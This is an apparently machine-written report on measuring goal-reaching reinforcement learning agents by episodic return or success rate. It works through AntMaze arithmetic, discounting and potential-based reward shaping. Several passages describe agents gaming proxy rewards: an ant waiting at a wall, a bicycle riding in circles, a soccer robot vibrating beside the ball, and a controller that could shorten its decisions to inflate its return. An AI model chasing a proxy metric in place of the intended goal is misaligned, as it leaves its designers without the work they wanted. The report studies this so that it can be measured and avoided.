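# Episodic reward and success rate as measures of goal-reaching reinforcement learning agents

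## Goals, rewards and success in AntMaze

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In a goal-reaching task, the designers also want the agent to arrive at a place or bring about a stated condition, such as a box lying on a marked spot. Researchers can therefore measure the agent by the total reward it collects in each attempt or by the share of attempts in which it reaches the goal. The two figures may rise together during training, but an agent can also earn a high total reward without ever reaching the goal.

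AntMaze is a family of simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a target. Researchers have used versions of it since 2016. The reward matches the goal in some versions but not in others, which makes AntMaze a good example for learning the vocabulary of goals, rewards and success.

### The terms

An episode is one attempt at the task. In AntMaze, the ant starts in one corner of the maze and walks until it reaches the goal or has used up, say, 1,000 steps. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. The ant's policy turns its posture, speed and position into forces at the joints. After every action, the physics simulator computes a new state and a reward. The return, or episodic reward, is the sum of those rewards over one episode, so an ant that receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 on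 every other step has a return of either 1 or 0.

Most learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward t steps into the episode is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward of 1 for reaching the target counts for 0.37 on step 100 and 0.018 on step 400. Here, "return" on its own means the undiscounted sum.

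A goal condition is a yes-or-no test on the state. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a paper on training robot arms, defines it as a function f_g(s) that equals 1 if the state s satisfies the goal g and 0 otherwise. In the current public version of the maze, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze*, the ant meets the condition when its torso is less than 0.5 metres from the target. Depending on the evaluator, an episode is a success if the ant meets the condition at any step, or only if it does so at the last step. The success rate is the share of evaluation episodes that are successes.

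A sparse reward changes only when the agent meets the goal condition. The ant receives 1 inside the half-metre circle and 0 everywhere else. A shaped reward, also called dense, varies before that point to guide learning. In the dense version of the same maze, the ant's reward on every step is minus its straight-line distance from the target, ignoring walls, so it receives −8 at eight metres and −7 at seven.

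An episode can end by termination or truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* defines termination as reaching an end that is part of the task, such as success, failure or a fall. In AntMaze, an episode normally terminates when the ant enters the circle. Truncation is a cut-off by an outside time limit, which stops an ant that is still wandering at step 1,000. One practical reason for such limits, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, is to keep an agent from going round in circles for ever. The difference matters for learning because no further reward can follow termination, whereas an ant that runs out of time could have gone on collecting reward.

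### A robot that must walk and also find its way

The ant has a torso and four legs, and each leg has two hinges, one at the hip and one lower down. An action is a list of eight numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques, or turning forces, at the eight joints. The simulator holds each action for a twentieth of a second, so an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 50 seconds and requires 8,000 torque values. The ant crosses the floor only if the sequence of torques produces a gait, which the agent has to discover because no single action means "forward" or "left".

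The ant also has to find a route to the target. In many mazes, a wall stands between the start and the target, so the route first leads away from the target. An ant that has learned to walk, but always moves in the direction that brings it nearer to the target, gets stuck against the wall. With a sparse reward, an ant that has not yet learned to walk will hardly ever reach the target by chance, so it gets almost no reward to learn from.

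The first results showed how much harder the maze makes the ant's task. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) presented 31 simulated control tasks. In one, the ant only had to run forward, and its reward was based mainly on its forward speed. Trust region policy optimisation, one of the strongest algorithms tested, averaged a return of 730 on this task during training, compared with 13 for random actions. Another task put the same robot in a fixed maze and gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal region and 0 otherwise. All six algorithms with a reported result on the maze task averaged 0.0, the same as random actions, after 500 training rounds of 50,000 simulation steps each.

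Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this maze for an agent with two levels. They rewarded the ant at every step according to distance, but evaluated it with a separate measure of success. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, went back to a sparse reward of 0 or 1. They offered three maze layouts and made AntMaze a test of offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded movements instead of from its own attempts. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, added larger mazes, increased the number of steps the longest task needs from about 400 to about 1,000, and scored each agent by its average success rate over five pairs of start and goal. On the standard recordings, their best hierarchical method reached 96 per cent in the medium maze and 65 per cent in the giant one, where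 the best of the other five methods reached 16 per cent. The task remains in use. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its mazes from OGBench, and *MAGE* (2026) describes AntMaze as one of the hardest tasks in offline reinforcement learning.

Hierarchical agents suit the maze because they separate walking from route-finding. In the agent of Nachum and colleagues, a high-level controller receives the state once every c steps and sets a subgoal, which is a desired change in the ant's position and posture. A low-level controller produces the eight torques on every step. Its reward is the negative of the distance between the state the ant has reached and the state the subgoal specifies, and this reward does not take the maze's target into account. The high-level controller learns from the maze's own reward, summed over the c steps. The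 low-level controller can therefore start learning to move from the first step, long before the ant first reaches the end of the maze, while the high-level controller makes far fewer decisions and can use them to choose the route. Each controller has its own return, and neither return necessarily equals the agent's success rate.

### Success rate as a return

The relation between the two measures is easy to write down. Let r₁, r₂, …, r_T be the rewards of one episode, and let S equal 1 if the episode is a success and 0 if it is not. For a policy π, the expected return J and the success probability p are

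J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

p(π) = E[S]

where E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. The second line holds because the average of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. A published success rate is an estimate of p from a limited number of episodes.

If the ant receives a reward of 1 on the step at which the evaluator would record a success, at most once per episode, and 0 on all other steps, then the rewards of each episode add up to S, and J(π) = p(π). Success rate is therefore a return under this particular reward. Duan and colleagues used a reward of this kind, so their score of 0.0 can be read as a success rate of zero, to the precision they reported.

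For any other reward it helps to split the return by outcome. Write W(π) for the average return in the episodes where the policy succeeds and L(π) for the average in those where it fails. Then

J(π) = p(π) · W(π) + (1 − p(π)) · L(π)

If W and L are the same for every policy and W is larger than L, then J increases linearly with p, so return and success rate rank all policies in the same order. Raising the reward for arrival from 1 to 10 does not change that order. More generally, the two rankings agree whenever expected return is any strictly increasing function of success probability.

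Under a shaped reward, W and L usually depend on the policy, so the guarantee no longer holds. In an invented example with a distance reward, ant A reaches the target in 60 per cent of its episodes. Its average return is −200 when it succeeds and −600 when it fails, because its failures take it to remote parts of the maze, so its expected return is −360. Ant B reaches the target in only 20 per cent of its episodes, also with an average return of −200, but it ends its failed episodes fairly close to the target and averages −300 in them. Its expected return is −280, which is higher than A's even though A succeeds three times as often.

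### The objection that reward defines the task

One might reply that B is the better agent, because an agent's only purpose is to maximise its reward. On this view, an agent with a high return has by definition done well, and designers who dislike the result should blame the reward they wrote. This view draws on the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as a reward to maximise. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among three implicit assumptions of the field that researchers ought to relax, but it is not a foolish idea, and many people work with it every day.

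The objection is partly right. B did what its training rewarded, so its learning was not at fault. The case of the two ants doesn't refute the reward hypothesis either, since success rate is also a return. The dispute is over which reward expresses the goal. For some tasks, nobody has stated a goal apart from the reward. The running task of Duan and colleagues, for example, has no finish line. The aim is to go forward as fast as possible and the reward is mostly forward speed, so a high return is about as good a definition of doing well as any.

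In goal-reaching work, however, researchers state the goal condition separately from the reward, and often before they choose one. Park and colleagues define their problem as a decision process without rewards, in which the aim is to reach any state from any other in the fewest steps. The Farama Foundation lets a user switch the maze from the sparse to the dense reward by adding one word to the environment's name. This changes the rewards the ant receives but not the target or the half-metre circle. Researchers who train an ant on distance still check whether it arrived, which would be hard to explain if the reward defined the task and the two versions were therefore unrelated tasks.

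Researchers who write shaped rewards tend to describe them as a way to help the agent learn. Andrychowicz and colleagues say that such a reward has to guide learning as well as reflect the task. After a series of failures with shaped rewards, they suggested that one possible cause was a "huge discrepancy" between the reward they were optimising and their condition for success. They gave binary success or failure as an example of "the metric we truly care about". In work of this kind, and I think in the field at large, the distance reward is there to get the ant to the target, and an ant that earns it without arriving has not done the task.

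A shaped reward is a proxy, a quantity that people measure or optimise in place of the one they want. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

How often a proxy is safe from this is partly a mathematical question. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if an increase in its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the opposite case in symbols: two rewards, with expected returns J₁ and J₂, are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ for which

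J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

Ants B and A are such a pair, with distance as the first reward and success as the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable proxies are very rare when the set contains every stochastic policy, meaning every policy that may choose its actions at random. Two rewards that don't order all policies identically are then unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. A distance reward will therefore almost certainly rank some pair of ants differently from success, though training may never produce that pair. Skalse and colleagues also showed that non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist for a finite set of policies, such as the trained agents in a table of results, so return may still rank those agents correctly. Whether it does depends on the reward, the maze and what the ants have learned to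 do.

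## AntMaze with a distance reward: the ant that stops at the wall

Ants A and B and their returns were invented, but anyone can calculate the return of a given path through a maze with published dimensions. The maze of Nachum and colleagues is a good example because other groups have reused it and because of its geometry, which means that an ant that walks into the first wall and stays there can have a higher return than one that reaches the target.

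### The maze and its reward

The maze consists of square cells, each eight units wide. Seven open cells form a U-shaped corridor lying on its side. The ant starts at (0, 0), and in evaluation its target is at (0, 16), directly behind a wall.

| | x = 0 | x = 8 | x = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 16** | target | open | open |
| **y = 8** | wall | wall | open |
| **y = 0** | start | open | open |

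The reward at every step is again minus the ant's straight-line distance from the target. An episode always lasts 500 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time, even if the ant falls over. The episode is a success if the ant is within 5 units of the target on the last step. An ant that arrives early and stays put collects rewards near zero, the maximum, for the rest of the episode.

For each training episode, by contrast, Nachum and colleagues draw a target at random from the whole square, with both coordinates between −4 and 20. Two of the square's nine cells are solid, so about two in nine training targets lie inside a wall, where the ant cannot stand. The best response to such a target is to walk up to the wall and wait, so a fair share of the training rewards stopping at the wall. If the target is at the centre of a wall cell, the ant can get within 4 units of it, which would even meet the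 condition for success. Because the ant observes its target's coordinates, a single policy can in principle still learn to stop at the wall for a target inside it and go round for a target behind it.

This is the wrong habit in evaluation. The target is 16 units from the start. An ant that follows the corridor is 22.6 units from the target at the first corner, (16, 0), and 16 units from it again at the second, (16, 16), so for the first two thirds of the route it is never closer than when it started. An ant that walks straight ahead is only 12 units from the target when it meets the wall at (0, 4), and every short move it can make from there increases the distance. To get round the end of the wall, it would first have to let the distance grow to about 17 units. The spot at the wall is a local optimum, a place better than everything near it but not the best in the maze.

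### What each path earns

The returns below were calculated for this report from these coordinates and are not results from the paper. They assume a point-sized ant that walks the 48-unit route along the middle of the corridor at constant speed and stops when it reaches the target.

Take first an ant fast enough to finish the route in 300 steps, which means 0.16 units a step, but which walks straight at the target instead. It meets the wall after 25 steps, during which its distance averages 14. It spends the other 475 steps at a distance of 12. Its return is

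−(25 × 14 + 475 × 12) = −6,050

An ant that stands still for the whole episode earns −16 on each of 500 steps, or −8,000.

For an ant that takes the correct route, the calculation needs the average distance along each of the three legs. On the first leg it is

(1/16) ∫₀¹⁶ √(x² + 16²) dx ≈ 18.36

The second leg mirrors the first and has the same average distance. On the third leg the distance falls steadily from 16 to 0, so the average is 8. The average over the whole route is 14.91, so an ant that arrives at step T has a return of about −14.91T. An ant that arrives at step 300 gets about −4,470, which is well above the return of the ant at the wall.

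A slower ant loses that advantage. If the ant at the wall walks at the same speed as the one that takes the route, it needs T/12 steps to reach the wall, and its return is −(6,000 + T/6). The two returns are equal when

14.91T = 6,000 + T/6, so T ≈ 407

An ant that arrives after about step 407 counts as a success but has a lower return than an ant that never left the wall. For example, an ant that arrives at step 450 has a return of −6,710, compared with −6,075 for the ant at the wall. In the most extreme case, a successful ant comes within 5 units of the target just as the episode ends, and its return is about −8,180, lower than that of the ant that stood still.

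Ants that have learned only part of the route get the lowest returns. An ant that spends the episode covering two thirds of the route, and runs out of time at the second corner, gets about −9,180, compared with −6,050 for the ant that stops at the wall, even though it has learned most of what the task requires. An agent in the middle of training might reach the goal at step 450 in half its episodes and get only to the second corner in the other half. Its average return would be about −7,950, still lower than that of the ant at the wall, but its success rate would be 50 per cent rather than zero. Anyone choosing between these saved versions of the agent by return would therefore discard the one that reaches the goal half the time.

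These numbers depend on the path. A point-sized ant that cut both corners as tightly as possible would walk only 33.3 units, less than along the middle of the corridor, at an average distance of 11.85 from the target. If it reached the target before step 500, its undiscounted return would be higher than that of the ant at the wall. If it only just came within 5 units of the target by the last step, its return would still be lower, at −6,750 compared with −6,140. A real ant's legs keep it from cutting the corners so tightly, so its path falls somewhere between these two. How often return and success disagree in this maze therefore depends on how fast the ant walks and how tightly it cuts the corners, but they can disagree on either path.

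The other two navigation tasks that Nachum and colleagues built contain similar traps. In Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and a target at (0, 19). The ant has to go round to the left, push the block aside and then walk up. They point out that a greedy agent would push the block forward until it jams in the way. Going by the coordinates, that leaves the ant about 7 units from the target, earning about −7 a step, and a rough estimate like the one above puts the break-even arrival at about step 325. In Ant Fall, a chasm separates the ant from the target, and the ant has to push a block into it as a bridge. An ant that drops into the chasm cannot climb out, but it can walk to the far side and end about 8 units from the target. The nearest point on the ant's original side is 15 units away, so dropping in can earn a higher distance reward than staying on that side.

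### How discounting changes the order

All these returns are undiscounted. Nachum and colleagues define the agent's aim as a sum of rewards discounted at every step, and they set the discount factor to 0.99 for both controllers of their agent, HIRO. The table shows the returns of five of the ants under two ways of applying 0.99. The ant that stops at the wall walks at the same speed as the one that reaches the target by step 300.

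| Behaviour | Success | No discount | 0.99 at every step | 0.99 at every tenth step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the wall and stays | no | −6,050 | −1,240 | −4,790 |
| Stands still | no | −8,000 | −1,590 | −6,320 |
| Covers two thirds of the route | no | −9,180 | −1,720 | −7,250 |
| Arrives at step 300 | yes | −4,470 | −1,650 | −3,990 |
| Arrives at step 450 | yes | −6,710 | −1,740 | −5,630 |

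With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the ant at the wall and the ant that stands still both earn a higher return than the ant that arrives at step 300. The first 100 steps, when the successful ant is walking away from the target, carry about 64 per cent of the total weight, while the 200 steps it spends at the target without penalty carry only 4 per cent. Under this discount, an ant has to arrive by about step 134 to do better than the ant at the wall. Even if the ant that arrives at step 300 cuts the corners, it earns about −1,390, compared with −1,260 for an equally fast ant at the wall.

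HIRO's high-level controller does not learn from this sum. It adds up the rewards between one subgoal and the next without discounting them, and applies the discount only from one decision to the next. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, a follow-up with the same lead author, confirm that their standard HIRO agent makes a decision every ten steps. The controller's estimate Q of the value of setting subgoal g in state s therefore has to satisfy

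Q(s_t, g_t) ≈ R_t + R_{t+1} + … + R_{t+9} + 0.99 · Q(s_{t+10}, g_{t+10})

where R is the maze's own reward. A reward at step 300 now counts for 0.74 of its face value instead of 0.05. The steps after arrival carry 34 per cent of the total weight, and the order of the two ants reverses: −3,990 for the success and −4,790 for the ant at the wall. The break-even arrival moves from step 134 to about step 372, close to the undiscounted 407. HIRO also multiplies its high-level rewards by 0.1 in training, but this shrinks every return equally and leaves the order alone.

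Even with the same reward and maze, two ants can therefore rank one way under the objective stated at the start of the paper, with the discount factor set to 0.99, and the opposite way under the sum that the high-level controller learns to maximise. A reader who knows only that an agent uses "a distance reward and a discount of 0.99" cannot tell whether waiting at the wall is a mistake under the sum that agent learns to maximise.

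*Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2022) describes discounting once per decision as the usual convention for hierarchical agents. It also warns that a controller able to influence how long its decisions last can manipulate their length to increase its sum of rewards, usually at the expense of the task. For example, if the controller of the ant at the wall made a new decision at every step instead of every tenth, its discounted return would rise from −4,790 to −1,240 while the ant stayed in the same place. HIRO's controller cannot do this because its decision interval is fixed.

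The time limit also matters, because the sums in the table stop at step 500. A learner that treats the limit as a truncation would also count the rewards beyond it. The ant at the wall would then receive −12 a step forever. With a discount at every tenth step, its value would drop to about −12,050, lower than that of any ant that reaches the target within the 500 steps. With a discount at every step, its value would drop only from −1,240 to about −1,250, still higher than that of the ant that arrives at step 300.

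The 2019 experiments offer indirect evidence that this affects real agents. Nachum and colleagues separated two intervals that normally go together. The first is the number of steps for which the agent keeps a subgoal while it gathers experience, and the second is the number of steps over which the high-level controller sums rewards when it learns. In AntMaze, changing the first had no observed effect, but using more than one step for the second was crucial to solving the task. This fits the arithmetic, because with an interval of one step the 0.99 discount applies at every step, which favours stopping at the wall.

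Discounting is probably only part of the explanation, though. Longer intervals also carry reward information back to earlier decisions faster, which is the benefit the experiment was designed to test. And discounting alone should produce a gradual improvement as the interval grows, but once the interval was longer than one step, further increases made no consistent difference.

### What HIRO achieved

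HIRO got past the wall. Nachum and colleagues report success rates of 99 per cent on Ant Maze, 92 per cent on Ant Push and 66 per cent on Ant Fall, averaged over ten training runs with different random seeds. The figures are for the best policy found during 10 million steps of training. Each run was evaluated over 50 episodes after every 50,000 steps, so it had about 200 chances to produce its best score, which raises every method's results somewhat. This can hardly explain the gap between HIRO and its competitors on Ant Maze. All but one of them scored zero, and the exception, a variant that rewarded the low-level controller for moving in the right direction, averaged 16 per cent. An agent without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

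The reported measure depends on the task. For a fourth task, Ant Gather, the learning curves show average reward, and HIRO scores 3.02. The ant receives 1 for each apple it collects and −1 for each bomb. It has no place to reach, and the reward is a fair measure of what it should do. For the three navigation tasks, the curves show success rate, although the agent learned from distance in all three. The published results therefore contain no example of a high return paired with a failure. They also don't show how competitors with a success rate of zero on Ant Maze failed. Such a competitor may have waited at the wall, stood at the start or run out of time at the second corner, and its return would help to distinguish these cases.

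A remark in the appendix suggests that the distance reward trapped a competing agent. SNN4HRL is a hierarchical method that first learns a set of walking skills, here six, and then trains a high-level controller to choose among them. Nachum and colleagues tried it in the mazes with both sparse and dense rewards. They write that the dense rewards did not help much because the policy would "often quickly converge to local optimum", but they do not say which optimum. In this maze the obvious candidate is the spot at the wall, though shuffling about near the start could also be a local optimum.

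The discount factor alone cannot explain the difference in results. SNN4HRL's high-level controller also chose a new skill every ten steps and used a discount factor of 0.99, yet it scored zero on Ant Maze. A suitable discount factor can give the long way round a higher discounted return than waiting at the wall. But the agent still has to find that policy, and while learning it must pass through behaviour that earns less than waiting.

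The random training targets may have helped HIRO to find the route. For a target at (16, 0), the distance reward points straight along the first corridor. For one at (16, 16), the distance shrinks all the way, from 22.6 at the start to 16 at the corner and then to 0. Even for (8, 16), which is close to the evaluation target at (0, 16), the distance grows by only about two units along the correct route before it shrinks again. An agent that practises on all of these targets learns most of the route without having to move much further from any of them, and it may then be able to extend the route to (0, 16). This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

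### Why the distance reward stayed in use

If a distance reward can favour the wrong ant, the natural remedy is to reward the ant only for reaching the target. Huang, Liu and Su (2019) compared the two kinds of reward in *Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching*, while testing their own method. They trained HIRO, using its published code, in a U-shaped maze measuring 24 by 24 units, the same overall size as the maze above. The agent received a dense reward in one condition and, in the other, −1 on every step until it came close to the target and 0 once it was there.

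With the sparse reward, HIRO's success rate was 0 at every check up to 2 million steps. With the dense distance reward, it was still 0 at 1 million steps, then rose to 10 per cent at 1.25 million, 40 per cent at 1.5 million and 80 per cent at 2 million. Until it first reaches the goal, an agent on the sparse reward receives −1 whichever subgoals its high-level controller sets. The distance reward does vary with the ant's position, although it is sometimes higher at the worse of two positions.

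The method of Huang and colleagues depends less on the distance reward. It picks well-spread states from the agent's past experience as landmarks, estimates the distances between neighbouring landmarks, and plans a shortest path through them. It also relabels failed attempts as successful attempts to reach wherever the ant ended up, a technique from *Hindsight Experience Replay*. The agent reached 90 per cent with the distance reward and 50 per cent with the sparse one, so an agent can learn this maze without a distance reward, though less well. Huang and colleagues attribute HIRO's failure on the sparse reward to its lack of relabelling.

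The experiment stopped at 2 million steps, a fifth of the training behind HIRO's original results, so the zero success rates with the sparse reward do not prove that HIRO could never learn from it. They do explain why someone would keep training on distance while judging on success. The distance reward worked better for training, producing many arrivals where the sparse reward produced none, but it is worse for ranking finished agents because it can score a waiting ant above an arriving one.

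### Return and success plotted side by side

Papers that use this maze rarely show both measures for the same agents. Kreidieh, Parajuli and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, do so for one variant of it. Their method, called CHER, starts from the same two-level design as HIRO and changes what the high-level controller tries to maximise. If η_m is the expected discounted return of the high-level controller and η_w that of the low-level one, CHER maximises

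η_m + λη_w

where λ is a small weight, 0.005 in an early version of the maze experiment. The high-level controller thus loses something when it sets subgoals that the low-level controller fails to reach.

In the variant with both measures, the ant must infer its own position from an overhead image of the maze. Separate curves show the success rate and the average return, where return is the sum of the negative distances from the target. Kreidieh and colleagues describe CHER as performing comparably to HIRO and training moderately faster in wall-clock time. They apply this description to both measures and report no conflict between them. This does not establish that return and success rate rank the two methods the same way, and a near tie would be a weak test in any case. A more informative test would compare an agent that often waits at the wall with one that often reaches the target late.

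Averaging over several targets can also make such a difference harder to see. In the ordinary version of the maze, Kreidieh and colleagues evaluate the ant at (16, 0), (16, 16) and (0, 16), and only the last is behind the wall. At the constant speed used above, the returns for successful walks to the three targets are about −800, −2,640 and −4,470, which average −2,640. If the ant reaches the first two targets but waits at the wall for the third, the average is −3,160. Its success rate drops from 100 to 67 per cent, but the drop in average return could also come from walking somewhat more slowly to all three targets.

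An early version of CHER and the standard hierarchical agent performed about equally on the first target, where the ant only has to walk forward. On the harder targets, CHER reached its best performance well before the standard agent did. We would expect this from the maze's geometry, since walking straight reaches the first target but not the last.

A trained ant does walk into the wall in a related maze, Ant Four Rooms, which Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2020) describe in a blog post. The ant has to reach one of the other three corners of a space divided into four rooms. The standard hierarchical agent could reach the two adjacent rooms. When the target was in the diagonally opposite room, it headed straight for the target and hit the walls instead of going through an adjacent room.

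Kreidieh and colleagues attribute the difference to cooperation between the two levels. A standard high-level controller has trouble distinguishing subgoals that lead to poor rewards from subgoals that the low-level controller cannot reach. In the original maze, HIRO's subgoals may lie up to 10 units away along each axis, so when the ant is at (0, 4), the high-level controller can set a subgoal on the far side of the wall. The low-level controller will try to reach it and fail. CHER also penalizes the high-level controller for that failure, and the agent learned to reach the diagonal room.

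## Robot arms and bicycles trained on shaped rewards

Researchers had problems with shaped rewards long before the first ant-maze tasks. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

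A bicycle agent that earns one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal, and loses nothing for moving away, can score more by circling than by riding to the goal. If the goal is far away, each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away, which earns 60 points. Riding straight to a goal a kilometre away earns 1,000 points once, so the circling agent overtakes that score after 17 laps and can keep earning points until the episode ends.

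Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, discuss the bicycle and a soccer-playing robot. The robot's designers rewarded it for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer, and it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Both agents were rewarded for approaching and not penalized for moving away, so they could collect the same reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace well-known bugs of this kind to rewards that lack a particular mathematical form, and show how to build rewards that have it.

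### Charging for retreat

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of university slides on the 1999 paper, simplifies the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Every move has a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100, so the direct route from the first position earns 97. If each forward move before the last one gets a bonus of 3, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. An agent that moves back and forth between two positions then gains 1 per round trip, without limit. If each step back also gets a penalty of 3, the round trip earns −2, as it did without the bonus. Every route from the first position to the goal then earns 9 more than it did originally, so the direct route earns 106.

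The remedy of Ng and colleagues generalises this bookkeeping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the more promising the state looks. On a step from s to s′, the agent receives the task's own reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's chain, γ is 1, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. Each step adds the potential of the new state and subtracts the potential that the previous step added. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this intuition for the method.

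Over T steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount. Everything cancels except the two ends:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode has no end, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Write V^π(s₀) for the discounted return that a policy π can expect from s₀ under the task's own reward, and V′^π(s₀) for the same quantity with F added. Then

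V′^π(s₀) = V^π(s₀) − Φ(s₀)

The shift is the same for every policy, so it does not change how policies rank from that start. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too.

The slides prove the result for the best policy by another route. The best achievable value Q*(s, a) of action a in state s satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets it equal to the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

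Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and its solution is Q* − Φ. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it does not change which action is best.

The proof holds even if Φ is a poor guess. A bad potential can slow learning, but it does not change the ranking of policies. A perfect potential would equal the best achievable value of each state, and every state of the shaped task would then have a best value of zero. Ng and colleagues approximated this potential in their grid-world experiment. A move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random one otherwise, so they divided the distance to the goal in grid squares by 0.8 and used the negative of the result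 as the potential.

The theorem also has a converse. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it, only a reward of this form, apart from rescaling, is guaranteed to preserve the best policies when the designer knows nothing about the task's transitions or rewards.

### Why the logged return can still mislead

The theorem compares discounted values from one start state, over episodes that either never end or end in a state with zero potential. Researchers usually log the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode of limited length, averaged over many start states. The logged sums can therefore fail to preserve the ranking of policies even when the discounted values the agent learns from preserve it.

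When an episode ends in a state with nonzero potential, its return keeps the term γ^T Φ(s_T), because no later step cancels it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that this term depends on the policy, since the agent's actions help to determine the final state. In an invented example without discounting, a bicycle starts 1 kilometre from its goal, and the episode ends when it arrives or falls over. Arrival earns 1, and the potential is −2 for each kilometre that remains. Rider A arrives in half its episodes, with a return of 1 + 2 = 3, and falls over at the start in the other half, with a return of 0, so it averages 1.5. Rider B falls 100 metres short of the goal every time, yet has a higher average return of −0.2 + 2 = 1.8.

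The standard fix, which Marek Grześ proposed in 2017, is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends. Both riders then gain 2 from shaping in every episode. A averages 2.5 and B gets 2, and the difference of 0.5 equals the difference in their success rates.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback of setting the final potentials to zero. If the task rewards only reaching the goal, all episodes that miss it have the same total reward, whether the bicycle fell at the start or just short of the finish. The paper's method therefore leaves the final potentials nonzero, giving up the guarantee to try to speed up learning.

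Truncation also leaves behind a potential, Φ(s_T). A learner that bootstraps past the time limit adds its estimate of the remaining shaped value, V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover potential. The logged episode reward includes only rewards up to the time limit, so Φ(s_T) remains in it. If the deadline is part of the task, the potential must drop to zero at the deadline, so it must depend on time as well as state. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to such potentials in 2012.

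Leaving out the discount does something stranger. The plain sum of the added rewards is

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_T)]

If the potential is minus the distance to the target, the last part is positive and grows with every step the agent spends far away. Suppose a robot arm has 100 steps to move a box that starts 30 centimetres from its target, with γ = 0.98. An arm that never touches the box gets a shaping bonus of 30 − 0.98 × 30 = 0.6 on every step, or 60 in all. An arm that puts the box on the target in the first step gets 30 and nothing afterwards. The idle arm's logged bonus is therefore twice that of the perfect arm. Discounting the bonuses ranks the two correctly, with 26 for the idle arm and 30 for the perfect one.

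Different start states cause a further problem, because the shift −Φ(s₀) depends on the start. This doesn't matter if every agent faces the same mixture of starts. But if one arm is tested on boxes 10 centimetres from their targets and another on boxes 30 centimetres away, the shift adds about 20 more points to the second arm's discounted return, even if that arm performs no better. Unequal starts also bias comparisons of success rates, but in the opposite direction, since nearby boxes are presumably easier to place.

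### The arms that left the box alone

Many shaped rewards do not have the potential-based form, and many replace the task's own reward instead of adding to it. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several such rewards in 2017 on a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The arm had three tasks:

- In pushing, it had to move a box to a spot on the table with its fingers locked.
- In sliding, it had to hit a puck so that the puck came to rest at a spot beyond the arm's reach.
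- In pick-and-place, it had to lift a box to a point in the air.

The object started at a random place in a square under the gripper. The square was 30 centimetres across for the box and 20 for the puck. An episode was a success if the object ended within 7 centimetres of the target in pushing and pick-and-place, or within 20 centimetres in sliding. The box and the puck were both 5 centimetres wide, so an episode could count as a success even if the box missed the target by more than its own width.

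DDPG, a standard algorithm, solved none of the three tasks with a sparse reward of −1 on every step until the object was close enough and 0 from then on. With hindsight relabelling, which Huang and colleagues later used in the ant maze, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with rewards of the form

r = λd^p − d′^p

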